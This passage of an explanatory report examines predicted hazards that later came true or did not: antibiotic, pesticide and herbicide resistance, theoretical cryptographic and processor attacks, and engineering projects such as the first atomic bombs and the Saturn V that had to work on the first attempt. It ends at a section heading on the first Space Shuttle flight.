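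The latest generation of models, run around 2020, fits the record less well than earlier generations. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* reports that on average they warm about 25% faster than the observed rate over the past 55 years, because some have a climate sensitivity above 5°C. The IPCC therefore made its own, lower projections for its 2021 report. Most of those 55 years had passed before the models were run, so the comparison mainly tests how well they reproduce the past.

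Other researchers argue that the models were not too hot. IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more* describes a 2026 study which found that the three decades used to judge the models were unusually cool. The researchers also compared the models with satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the atmosphere. Those measurements do not depend on where the ocean stores heat, but they go back only to 2001. If the study is right, the world will warm about 25% more than official projections indicate.

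## Resistance to antibiotics and pesticides

Antibiotics and pesticides often stop working after people have used them for a while, because the bacteria and pests evolve resistance. If a few members of a population can survive a poison and pass that ability to their offspring, the poison kills their competitors and leaves them to multiply.

If a mutation protecting bacteria from a drug arises once in every 100 million cells, a patient's infection of a billion cells would contain about ten resistant ones. The drug would kill almost all the others. After 27 rounds of division, the resistant cells would bring the population back to a billion, and the drug would no longer work.

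If the patient took a second drug at the same time, and mutations causing resistance to it were equally rare and arose independently, only one cell in 10¹⁶ would resist both. Only about one such patient in ten million would have even one of these cells. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for this reason. Giving the drugs one after the other would work much less well, because the ten survivors of the first drug could grow back to a billion before the patient started the second, and about ten of those would resist both.

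The calculation fails if the two kinds of resistance are not independent. A single mutation can protect against both drugs, for example by helping the cell pump them out. Bacteria can also pass genes to each other on small loops of DNA called plasmids, sometimes with several resistance genes on one loop. *The Silent Pandemic* (Orsini, Spagnolo and Martini, 2026) reports that scientists in Japan recognized this in the early 1960s, after dysentery bacteria resistant to several drugs had become more common there every year since 1957.

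### Does resistance come before exposure?

In the early 1940s biologists disagreed about where resistant bacteria came from. When they added a virus to a cloudy culture of bacteria, the culture cleared as the cells died, but it often turned cloudy again within days as resistant bacteria grew. Some biologists thought contact with the virus had made a few cells resistant. Others thought those cells had mutated earlier and survived while the virus killed the rest. If the second group was right, a large population could contain cells resistant to a drug before anyone had invented it, and people could expect resistance without waiting to see it.

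Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, tested whether contact with a virus makes bacteria resistant or whether resistant mutants arise before contact. They grew many separate cultures, each from a few hundred bacteria at most, and then exposed them all to the virus. If contact caused resistance, every cell would have the same small chance of surviving, so the cultures should contain similar numbers of survivors, with a variance about equal to the average. If mutations happened during growth, an early mutant would have hundreds of descendants and a late one only a few, so most cultures should contain few survivors and a handful should contain a great many.

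They first checked that their counting method did not create such differences. Ten samples from a single culture had an average of 16.7 resistant colonies, with a variance of 15. Separate cultures varied far more. In one experiment with 87 cultures, the average was 28.6 and the variance was 6,431. Four cultures had more than 200 resistant bacteria and 29 had none. If contact with the virus had caused the resistance, the chance that a given culture would have none would have been e⁻²⁸·⁶, or less than one in a trillion.

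The 29 cultures without resistant bacteria also gave an estimate of the mutation rate. If each culture has m mutations on average, a share e⁻ᵐ of the cultures should have none. Here that share was a third, so m was 1.1. Each culture had about 240 million bacteria, so the rate was about one mutation per 220 million. A second method, based on the average number of resistant bacteria, gave a rate several times higher, and Luria and Delbrück attributed the gap to an excess of early mutations. Ten is a low estimate for the patient in the example above, because some of the ten mutants would already have had descendants.

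The geneticist Milislav Demerec soon repeated the test with a drug instead of a virus, using penicillin and *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound infections. *Genetic Aspects of Changes in Staphylococcus aureus* reports that 20 samples from one culture gave between 16 and 38 resistant colonies each, while 30 separate cultures gave between 9 and 839. Demerec published it in 1945, before Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, gave his famous warning about resistance.

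### What Fleming knew

In his December Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) imagined a Mr. X who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little. The surviving bacteria become resistant and infect his wife, who dies of pneumonia because penicillin no longer works. Fleming's moral was "If you use penicillin, use enough."

Fleming described the bacteria as being educated to resist penicillin, whereas Demerec's results indicated that the drug selects bacteria that are already resistant. But Demerec's experiments also gave a good reason to fear low doses. His original strain could not grow in more than 0.15 units of penicillin per cubic centimeter. He took survivors of a weak dose, exposed their descendants to a stronger one, and repeated this until he had a strain unaffected by 250 units, more than 1,600 times the original limit. Each step probably added another mutation. A full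 dose at the start would have killed the slightly resistant cells that he bred the rest from, though it would not stop bacteria that were already highly resistant.

Penicillin resistance had also been observed by the time Fleming gave his lecture in 1945. *An Enzyme from Bacteria able to Destroy Penicillin* (Abraham and Chain, 1940) had reported one cause of it five years earlier. Orsini and colleagues explain that Abraham and Chain mixed penicillin with an extract of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and within three hours the drug had lost all its power to stop bacterial growth. In 1942 Charles Rammelkamp and Thelma Maxon reported resistant *S. aureus* in hospital patients. Fleming himself told his audience that resistance had "occasionally happened in the body". AI Impacts, which gave antibiotic resistance the top score among the new cases in its survey of prescient actions, is therefore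 wrong that his warning came more than 20 years before the first documented cases of penicillin-resistant bacteria.

Resistance to other poisons had been observed even earlier. Between 1907 and 1909 the German scientist Paul Ehrlich saw the parasites that cause sleeping sickness become resistant to arsenic compounds in his laboratory and pass the resistance on to their descendants. In 1914 the entomologist A. L. Melander published "Can Insects Become Resistant to Sprays?" after testing a sulfur-lime spray on scale insects, which feed on fruit trees. The spray worked very well at one place in Washington State, but at another, Clarkston, 90% of the insects survived it. Even at ten times the strength, 74% survived, according to PCT's *First 'Superinsect' Reported 100 Years Ago* (2014).

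Melander had found a real difference between populations, but *Insecticide/acaricide resistance in fleas and ticks infesting dogs and cats* notes that he did not show spraying had caused it. The Clarkston insects might always have been hardier. Two years later, Quayle (1916) concluded in *Are scales becoming resistant to fumigation?* that selection could produce a strain of scale insect that better survived cyanide gas.

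Resistance had therefore already been observed when Fleming predicted that careless use of penicillin would turn it from a rare problem into a common one. His prediction soon came true. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that the share of staphylococcal strains resistant to penicillin rose from 12.5% in April 1946 to 38% in June 1947, and to 59% in 1948. Unlike in the case of Mr. X, most of this increase came from a small number of resistant strains spreading from person to person inside hospitals. Barber later found that nurses picked them up in their noses soon after starting work on the wards. She also blamed doctors for giving penicillin indiscriminately, especially to prevent infections. Taking a full dose would have done little to stop either the spread within hospitals or the indiscriminate prescribing.

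### Refuges for insects

Bt crops carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that makes them produce a protein deadly to certain caterpillars or beetles. Before farmers began planting these crops widely in 1996, biologists predicted that insects would become resistant and proposed a way to delay it. This makes Bt crops a cleaner test of the theory, although the prediction was not based on theory alone, since diamondback moths had already evolved resistance to Bt sprays in the field.

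The proposal was to plant ordinary crops near the Bt crops as a *refuge*, where insects without resistance could survive and breed. PCT quotes the entomologist Bruce Tabashnik as saying that Melander foreshadowed the idea in 1914. Refuges work best when resistance is recessive, meaning an insect needs two copies of the resistance gene, one from each parent, to survive on a Bt plant.

Suppose one gene copy in 1,000 is the resistant version. About one insect in 500 then has a single resistant copy, and one in a million has two. Of 10 million young insects, 8 million feed on Bt plants and 2 million in the refuge. Only about eight survive on the Bt plants, and almost all of them will mate with the far more numerous insects from the refuge. Their offspring inherit one resistant copy and die if they feed on Bt plants. The share of resistant copies rises only from 0.1% to 0.1004% in that generation.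 Without a refuge, the ten or so survivors could mate only with each other, and all their offspring would be resistant.

The result depends heavily on whether one copy of the resistance gene is enough for an insect to survive. If it were, about 16,000 insects would survive on the Bt plants instead of eight, and the share of resistant copies would rise to about 0.5% in one generation. The crop therefore has to produce enough of the protein to kill insects with one copy, and if it can't, farmers need much larger refuges.

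In 2023 Tabashnik, Jeffrey Fabrick and Yves Carrière reviewed the first 25 years of monitoring. They had data on 73 cases, each a combination of a pest species, a country and a Bt protein. In 26 cases the pest had become resistant enough to make the crop less effective, compared with three cases in 2005. In 17 more, the insects had become less susceptible but the crop still worked, and in the other 30 susceptibility had not declined. Insects tended to stay susceptible where refuges were plentiful and resistance was recessive.

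The pink bollworm, a caterpillar that eats cotton, responded very differently to Bt cotton in Arizona and India. Farmers in Arizona planted refuges from 1996, and the insect was still susceptible a decade later, when an eradication program began releasing sterile moths. Farmers in India started growing Bt cotton in 2002, but few planted refuges, and the insect was resistant to the original Bt protein there by about 2010. Refuges may not explain the whole difference, because the two places also differ in climate, seed and growing season.

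### Why weeds were supposed not to resist glyphosate

Glyphosate, which the American company Monsanto began selling as Roundup in 1974, kills plants by blocking an enzyme they need to make certain amino acids. In 1996 Monsanto introduced soybeans engineered to survive it, so farmers could spray whole fields while the crop was growing. A year later four of the company's scientists argued that weeds were unlikely to become resistant. Bradshaw, Padgette and colleagues (1997), in *Perspectives on Glyphosate Resistance*, gave several reasons:

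- Few plant species were naturally resistant, and long and extensive use had produced no verified case of weeds evolving resistance in the field.
- Researchers who deliberately tried to select resistant crop plants and cells had had little success.
- Changes to the enzyme that made it less sensitive to glyphosate might also make a weed less likely to survive.
- Engineers had needed complex manipulations to make crops resistant, which nature was unlikely to repeat.

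Monsanto had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but there was evidence for it. Glyphosate had been used heavily for more than 20 years, and by then many weeds would have become resistant to most other herbicides. But the paper's reference list includes a 1996 report of glyphosate-resistant ryegrass in Australia. Bradshaw and colleagues could fairly have said that a single conference report needed confirmation, but a second resistant ryegrass population was soon found.

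The field record was also a weak guide to what would happen next, because the new crops changed how people used glyphosate. Sandberg's warning about extending a negative result to new conditions applies here. By 1998 farmers were planting about 27 million acres of the soybeans, according to Iowa State University Extension's *Are Roundup Ready weeds in your future?*. If each acre had 100,000 weed seedlings, that would be 2.7 trillion weeds a year, and a mutation found in only one plant in a billion would occur in 2,700 of them. No laboratory could search that many plants, so failing to find resistance there was weak evidence that it would not appear in farmers' fields.

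Other scientists reached the opposite conclusion. Gressel (1997), in *Genetic Engineering Can Either Exacerbate or Alleviate Herbicide Resistance*, argued that giving crops resistance to a widely used herbicide that acts on a single target would increase the evolutionary pressure on weeds. Green Left's *Weeds could develop resistance to Roundup* (1997) describes another review, in which Gressel found fewer obstacles to glyphosate resistance than people had assumed. The Green Left article also says that many experts were dismissing plans to manage resistance as unnecessary.

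Weeds did evolve resistance to glyphosate, as Gressel had predicted. By 2000 glyphosate was failing to control horseweed in some Delaware fields where farmers had relied on it alone for three years. Resistant Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing weed of cotton and soybeans, appeared in Georgia a few years later. More than 50 weed species now have glyphosate-resistant populations.

Some weeds became resistant in ways that the reassurance had not ruled out. In 2010 Todd Gaines and colleagues reported that resistant Palmer amaranth carried between 5 and more than 160 times as many copies of the gene for the enzyme as ordinary plants. The enzyme itself was unchanged, but the plants made more of it than the herbicide could block. Other weeds keep glyphosate from reaching their growing tips. In 2015 Qin Yu and colleagues found Malaysian goosegrass with the same pair of changes to the enzyme that engineers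 had used to make a commercial glyphosate-resistant maize. This is close to what Bradshaw and colleagues had considered unlikely.

Bradshaw and colleagues were still partly right, because glyphosate resistance is hard to evolve. *Evolution In Action* notes that few cases have arisen in the many places where people use glyphosate between rows of trees and vines or before sowing. The documented cases came from places where people used it persistently and did little else to control weeds. *My view* attributes resistance in North America to the same lack of variety and recommends rotating crops and herbicides. The 1997 argument wrongly treated an event that is unlikely for any one plant as unlikely across all of them.

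### How soon, and how much harm

Theory gave good reason to expect resistance wherever people kept using the same poison, but it poorly predicted when resistance would appear. The dates below come mostly from Chambers (2001), *The changing epidemiology of Staphylococcus aureus*, and from *Acaricides Resistance in Ticks*.

| Chemical | Target | Introduced | Years until first report of resistance |
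|---|---|---|---|
| Methicillin | *S. aureus* | 1961 | Less than 1 |
| Penicillin | *S. aureus* | 1941 | 1–2 |
| Pyrethroids | Ticks | 1977 | 2 |
| Macrocyclic lactones | Ticks | 1981 | 20 |
| Glyphosate | Weeds | 1974 | 22 |
| Vancomycin | *S. aureus* | 1956 | 40 |

Resistance that appears early may still spread slowly. Chambers wrote that the question was "not whether resistance will occur, but how prevalent resistance will become". Chambers estimates that a quarter of *S. aureus* strains in hospitals were resistant to penicillin within about six years, but that methicillin resistance took 25 to 30 years to reach the same level. One likely reason is that the gene for the enzyme that destroys penicillin is usually on a plasmid, which moves easily between bacteria. The gene for methicillin resistance is on the main chromosome and rarely moves, so the resistant infections found worldwide come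 from only a few ancestral strains. Someone who knew only that bacteria mutate and that drugs select the survivors could not have predicted this difference in speed.

The Global Burden of Disease study, published in *The Lancet* in 2024, attributed 1.14 million deaths in 2021 to antibiotic-resistant bacteria, meaning that these people would have lived if their infections had been treatable. It counted 4.71 million deaths among people with resistant infections, including many who might have died even if the drugs had worked. Orsini and colleagues give the study's forecasts for 2050 as 1.91 million and 8.22 million, and repeat another forecast that resistance could become the world's leading cause of death by then. The smaller figure doesn't support that second forecast, since coronary heart disease already kills about 9 million people a year.

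## Computer attacks that were theoretical before they were practical

A theoretical attack on a computer system shows that a security claim is false in principle, but carrying it out would require resources nobody yet has or conditions that do not yet exist. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) explains that cryptographers call an encryption method "broken" as soon as it gives less security than they first believed, even if an attack would still take enormous effort. They measure security in *bits*. A method has 128 bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and each bit lost halves the number of steps.

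A theoretical attack has better support than most hazard predictions because other people can check the mathematics or try the attack on a weakened version of the system. These checks are much less useful for predicting when anyone will use the attack. Attackers can also read the paper, so publishing it may help them if defenders ignore the warning.

### Predictable connection numbers

*A Weakness in the 4.2BSD Unix TCP/IP Software* (Morris, February 1985) described how a distant computer could impersonate one that a network trusted. Computers running 4.2BSD, a version of the Unix operating system, accepted commands from certain trusted machines without a password.

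When one computer asks another for a connection over TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, the second replies with a starting number and the first must send it back. An impostor who claims a trusted machine's address never sees the reply, because it goes to the real machine. There are about 4.3 billion possible numbers, so a blind guess would almost certainly fail. But 4.2BSD, a version of Unix, raised its number by 128 every second and by 64 for each new connection, so anyone who had just made an ordinary connection could predict the next number.

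Network World reports that vendors generally tried to close the hole only after a well-publicized attack in 1994. On Christmas Day that year, an intruder used Morris's method to break into the computers of Tsutomu Shimomura, a security expert in San Diego. Most accounts blame the hacker Kevin Mitnick. The attack had required few resources throughout the ten years, so the delay reflects when someone chose to use it rather than when it became possible.

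Bellovin (1996) wrote in *Defending Against Sequence Number Attacks* that such attacks had become a serious threat. He proposed shifting the sequence numbers for each pair of computers by an amount calculated from a secret, so that attackers could learn nothing about other people's connections from their own. According to Network World, vendors did not add this protection when they patched the original hole.

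### The birthday bound and forged signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of bits that serves as its fingerprint. Digital signatures cover the fingerprint instead of the whole file. Someone who can make two files with the same fingerprint (a *collision*) can therefore get a harmless file signed and attach the signature to a harmful one.

Collisions are easier to find than they seem. If there are N possible fingerprints, k files form about k²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1/N chance of matching. So

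chance of a collision ≈ 1 − e^(−k²/2N)

The chance that at least two of k files share a fingerprint (a collision) reaches one half when k is about 1.18 times the square root of N, the number of possible fingerprints. This is called the *birthday bound* because the same calculation shows that a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. A 160-bit hash has 2¹⁶⁰ possible fingerprints, but someone needs only about 2⁸⁰ files to expect a collision.

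MD5, a hash function from the early 1990s, has a 128-bit output and therefore a birthday bound of 2⁶⁴. In 1996 the cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a collision in its core, but only from a starting value that the real function does not use. Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues produced real MD5 collisions in 2004, but the colliding files were meaningless data, which made the danger easy to dismiss. In 2008 another team used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. They gave it an expiry date in the past so that nobody could misuse it.

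In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, a spying program, on computers in Iran and other Middle Eastern countries. The discovery came 16 years after Dobbertin's result and eight years after Wang's. Flame's makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature, so that it could spread as a Windows update. Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer, found that they had used an unpublished collision method, so some attackers could do more than public research had shown.

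SHA-1, a 160-bit hash that the US government adopted in 1995, lasted longer. In 2005 Wang and two colleagues showed how to find a collision in 2⁶⁹ steps, about 2,000 times fewer than the birthday bound, though nobody could afford to try. Ten years later, *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, by Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, reported a collision in SHA-1's core after 10 days on 64 graphics processors and estimated that a full collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing.

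In February 2017 Stevens and a team that included Google researchers produced two PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* puts the cost at about $110,000, within the range forecast in 2015. The attack took about 2⁶³·¹ steps, so the same price per step gives a rough cost for the other methods:

| Task | Steps | Cost at 2017 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Matching one given file by brute force | 2¹⁶⁰ | $10³⁴ |
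| Finding any collision by brute force | 2⁸⁰ | $13 billion |
| Wang's attack of 2005 | 2⁶⁹ | $6.6 million |
| The attack of 2017 | 2⁶³·¹ | $110,000 |

Falling computer prices mattered too, and people could project them. In 2012 the security writer Bruce Schneier forecast that a SHA-1 collision would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. His forecast was too high, but it was close enough for browser makers to estimate how long they had. They had mostly stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates for websites by early 2017, and no attack like Flame is known to have used SHA-1.

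### Error messages that reveal secrets

Many systems encrypt a message in blocks of fixed size and fill up the last block with padding. The receiver decrypts the message and reports an error if the padding is wrong. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed that these reports can reveal the message, however strong the cipher is. An attacker who intercepts a block can send altered copies to the receiver, and each reply narrows down the value of one byte. A byte has 256 possible values, so reading a 16-byte block takes at most about 4,000 tries, compared with 2¹²⁸ for guessing a 128-bit key.

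In 2003 Vaudenay and three colleagues made this attack work against the encryption protocol used on the web, despite a reasonable objection that it would fail. The protocol encrypted its error messages and ended the connection after one error, so an attacker would get a single try. They told the errors apart by how long the replies took, and they targeted an email program that sent the same password over every new connection. They recovered the password in less than an hour.

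New versions of the attack appeared as engineers fixed the earlier ones. In 2010 Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong used the method against ASP.NET, Microsoft's software for building websites, and Microsoft issued an emergency patch. The Lucky Thirteen attack of 2013 used much smaller timing differences. In 2014 an attack called POODLE made browsers fall back to a protocol from 1996 that still had the weakness. Most of these repairs hid one signal but kept the design that produced it. The web's encryption protocol did not drop that design until its 2018 version.

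### Processor side channels

Timing is a *side channel*, a way for information to leak through how a system behaves rather than what it sends. Processors have side channels too. They keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so a program can tell whether another program has recently used certain data by timing how long the data takes to load.

In *The Intel 80x86 Processor Architecture* (1995), Olin Sibert, Phillip Porras and Robert Lindell warned that two cooperating programs could use cache timing to pass information that the system was supposed to block. By 2005 other researchers had used cache timing to steal encryption keys from a program that was not cooperating.

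The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, made public in January 2018, also exploited the way processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and carrying them out early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache. A program could cause the processor to use secret data during a wrong guess, then work out the data from the traces. Meltdown affected most Intel processors made since 1995.

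The 1995 paper identified the channel but not this way of using it, so it was a warning about a class of dangers rather than a prediction of Spectre. Even in 2017, experts nearly missed the attack. That July the researcher Anders Fogh published a "negative result" after failing to read protected memory in this way. Jann Horn at Google had already succeeded and had told the manufacturers in June.

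### Attacks that stayed impractical

Many theoretical attacks never become affordable. AES, the cipher that protects most stored and transmitted data, has been a US standard since 2001. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov and two colleagues found a way to recover a 128-bit AES key in about 2¹²⁶·¹ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. Cryptographers count this as a break, but it reduced the work by only about three quarters, which left far too much to carry out. If each step cost the same as in the SHA-1 attack, recovering one key would cost about $10²⁴. Even if that price halved every two years, it would take 126 years to fall to $110,000.

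Another attack on AES, from 2009, needs far fewer steps but works only on data encrypted with several keys that differ in ways the attacker knows. Well-designed systems choose their keys at random, so this condition does not arise. Other warnings were wrong. In 2002 Nicolas Courtois and Josef Pieprzyk suggested that attackers might break AES by solving a large system of equations, but researchers later found that the method did not work as hoped.

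Nobody has a full list of theoretical attacks, so there is no reliable figure for how many become practical. The gap between the computation an attack needs and what is feasible is more useful to know than whether a system has been called "broken". Wang's SHA-1 attack needed about 60 times as much computation as the 2017 SHA-1 attack, while the AES attack needs nine billion billion times as much. Even a large gap doesn't guarantee safety, because a new idea could close much of it at once.

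### Quantum computers

Public-key encryption lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key. Most of it relies on RSA, which is secure only if large numbers are hard to factor, or on elliptic curves, which are secure only if a related problem is hard. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Quantum computers would have a much smaller effect on AES, which encrypts data with a key both people already share, and longer keys can make up for it.

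No existing quantum computer comes close to breaking the keys in use. The machines make frequent errors, so engineers need many physical *qubits*, the quantum version of bits, to make one reliable qubit. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney reduced the number of qubits to less than a million, with a running time of under a week. In March 2026 researchers at Google estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic curve in minutes. As with SHA-1, researchers are finding more efficient attacks before anyone has the hardware to carry them out.

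This prediction is still pending. Shor's mathematics is not in doubt, but it does not prove that anyone can build a large enough machine. Bellovin, who proposed the repair to TCP, writes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that predictions vary widely on when, or even if, that will happen. A machine that factored numbers beyond the reach of ordinary computers would confirm the prediction, and the discovery of a physical limit that prevents keeping enough qubits reliable would refute it.

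Governments have already begun to act, because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, according to SMBlog, so a quantum computer built in the 2090s could still expose messages sent today. In 2015 the agency told its partners to prepare for *post-quantum* encryption, which relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first standards for it in 2024.

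### AI results that leave deployed systems unaffected

In October 2026 AI systems disproved several assumptions about how hard certain problems are. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic also published its own refutation.

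The result affects no deployed encryption. Engineers choose key lengths based on the best known attack on each encryption method, and they did not rely on the hypothesis. An attacker could in principle rewrite the search for an AES key as a 3-SAT problem, but it would have thousands of variables. An algorithm that saves time on very large problems might still be slower than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys.

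*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted two more assumptions with a proof that came from an Anthropic model. One was that the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero must grow roughly with the square of the list's length. The new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, which would save about 1% of the time on a list of a million numbers, even if the method had no extra overhead.

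These discoveries encouraged rumors that AI was close to solving P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that this speculation peaked in late November. A fast practical method for solving all such problems would break most encryption, but the question is still open.

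AI has also attacked particular encryption methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found with its model Claude Mythos Preview, neither of which affects any system in use:

- One greatly weakens HAWK, a signature method that NIST was still evaluating. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone can check it by running the code.
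- The other speeds up an attack on AES with 128-bit keys, but only on a version with seven rounds of scrambling, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The real cipher has ten.

On November 30 Anthropic published an attack on problems involving lattices, repeating grids of points in many dimensions that underlie the main post-quantum cryptography standards. SMBlog says that running the attack would take a quantum computer larger than the universe. The attack may still matter to theory as a sign that more regular lattices, which make encryption more efficient, are weaker than less regular ones. NIST (2026) assessed the work and remains confident in its standards.

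### Elliptic curves and the undisclosed weaknesses

Two other findings concern encryption that people use every day. The first removed a reason to suspect a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. The curves were built from "seed" numbers that the NSA had supplied without explanation. Critics feared that the NSA had tried many seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness that only it knew. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, recalls that the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator.

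In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that the curves' seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. This leaves much less room for a deliberate choice, so a backdoor is much less plausible. The finding does not change how strong the curves are.

The second finding does affect deployed systems. On December 2 three US agencies, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not name the methods at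 risk.

Outsiders have tried to infer which cryptographic methods are affected from the NSA's advice. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the advice tells operators of classified systems to look for several methods, including some that protect ordinary websites. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) notes that the list covers the common 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA or the 384-bit curve P-384, and concludes that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The list alone is weak evidence, because it mostly repeats the NSA's existing rules. Valsorda's better argument is that the agency was suddenly in such a hurry that it accepted a combined method it had previously advised against. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the head of the internet company Cloudflare said his company had received a briefing, and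 that he advised people to assume that RSA is affected too.

Cook describes a more specific rumor. The best known attack on an elliptic curve looks for a kind of collision, so the birthday bound gives a 256-bit key 128 bits of security. The rumored method would reduce that to a third of the key's length, about 85 bits, and make an attack nearly nine trillion times cheaper. Cook estimates that breaking one key would then cost between $10 million and $1 billion. If the cost were $100 million and halved every two years, it would fall to about $100,000 in 20 years. A 384-bit key would still have 128 bits of security against this method.

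The replacements also carry some risk. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice, because cryptographers have studied the post-quantum methods for less time and AI might find new attacks on them. Using an old and a new method together reduces this risk, since an attacker has to break both. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Soghoian warns that a rushed change across the internet could cost far more than a planned one and take important systems offline.

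## Engineering projects that had to work the first time

Engineers usually find out whether a new machine works by building one and trying it. Sometimes they can't, because they have material for only one or because the first one to fly must carry a crew. They then rely on calculations, partial tests and safety margins. Their record in such cases is relevant to AI because some researchers argue that alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals people intend, must succeed on the first critical attempt.

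### The Hiroshima and Trinity bombs

The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945 was the first of its design to explode. It used a gun to fire one piece of enriched uranium into another, and the two pieces exceeded the critical mass only when combined. They had to meet quickly, because a stray neutron could start the chain reaction too early and blow them apart before they released much energy. Calculations showed that an ordinary gun would be fast enough, because uranium gives off few stray neutrons.

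Scientists at Los Alamos tested almost every part of the Hiroshima bomb before it was used. They fired the gun with ordinary uranium, which can't explode, and aircrews dropped bombs without the enriched uranium to check the fuses. Otto Frisch's group measured the critical mass with the real material. In January 1945 the group also dropped a slug of enriched uranium compound through a hole in a nearly critical assembly, and for a fraction of a second prompt neutrons alone sustained a chain reaction. The only new step at Hiroshima was firing the gun with its full load of enriched uranium. A full test would have used most of the enriched uranium the United States had.

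Los Alamos had planned a similar gun for plutonium. Early samples from a particle accelerator suggested that it would work. But in 1944 the first plutonium from a reactor contained much more plutonium-240, which gives off so many stray neutrons that no gun would have been fast enough.

The laboratory switched to *implosion*, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Critical mass falls with the square of density, so doubling the density cuts it to a quarter. But the squeeze must be almost perfectly even, and nobody could calculate how the explosives would behave well enough to be sure it would be. Scientists practiced on other metals, with a radioactive source in the center to measure the compression. Shortly before the full test, a rehearsal without plutonium seemed to show the bomb would fail. Hans Bethe then worked out that the measurement would have looked the same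 even if the implosion had been perfect.

Implosion worked in the Trinity test of July 16, 1945, with a bigger explosion than most of the scientists had bet on. Both designs worked the first time, but it was reasonable to run a full test only of implosion. Partial tests would miss few of the ways the gun could fail, while no test with a substitute metal could show that a plutonium core would compress evenly and start its chain reaction at the right moment.

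### The first Saturn V

The Saturn V was the three-stage rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Engineers first planned to fly it with only the bottom stage working and to add the others on later flights. Wernher von Braun, who led its development, recalls in Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that at least ten uncrewed flights seemed necessary and the first landing might have come on flight 17.

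In 1963 George Mueller, NASA's head of human spaceflight, decided to fly all the stages together from the start. Von Braun thought this sounded reckless, but Mueller pointed out that water-filled dummy stages would be much shorter than real ones full of liquid hydrogen, which is very light. A rocket with dummy stages would therefore have a different shape and bend differently in flight, so the cautious approach would only partly have tested the real design.

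Engineers had already fired the first stage's five engines together on a stand and simulated whole flights electronically. They tested parts under somewhat harsher conditions than they expected in flight and gave each part a reliability figure, such as 0.9999998. The product of these figures had to stay above 0.99, which a rocket with about 50,000 essential parts could achieve if each part's figure were 0.9999998. That figure means one failure in five million uses. Nobody could test a rocket part that many times, so the figures must have depended partly on assumptions about how parts fail.

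An earlier version of the third stage had also flown on three smaller rockets in 1966, according to NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023). The first Saturn V flew without a crew on November 9, 1967. This was the first flight test of the two lower stages, the complete rocket, and the spacecraft's re-entry at the speed of a return from the Moon. The flight succeeded, and it carried instruments for 4,098 measurements, according to American Spacecraft's *Apollo 4*.

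The second flight, in April 1968, went much worse. The rocket shook lengthwise, two engines in the second stage stopped early, and the third stage failed to restart. A small fuel line in one engine had broken, and crossed wires then shut down a healthy engine as well. A similar break probably disabled the third stage. The successful first flight had therefore not revealed at least one serious fault. The lines had also survived ground tests, because frost formed on them and damped their vibration, but no frost forms in the near-vacuum at high altitude. Engineers reproduced the break in a vacuum chamber and redesigned the line. The next Saturn V carried three astronauts around the Moon that December.

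### The first Space Shuttle flight

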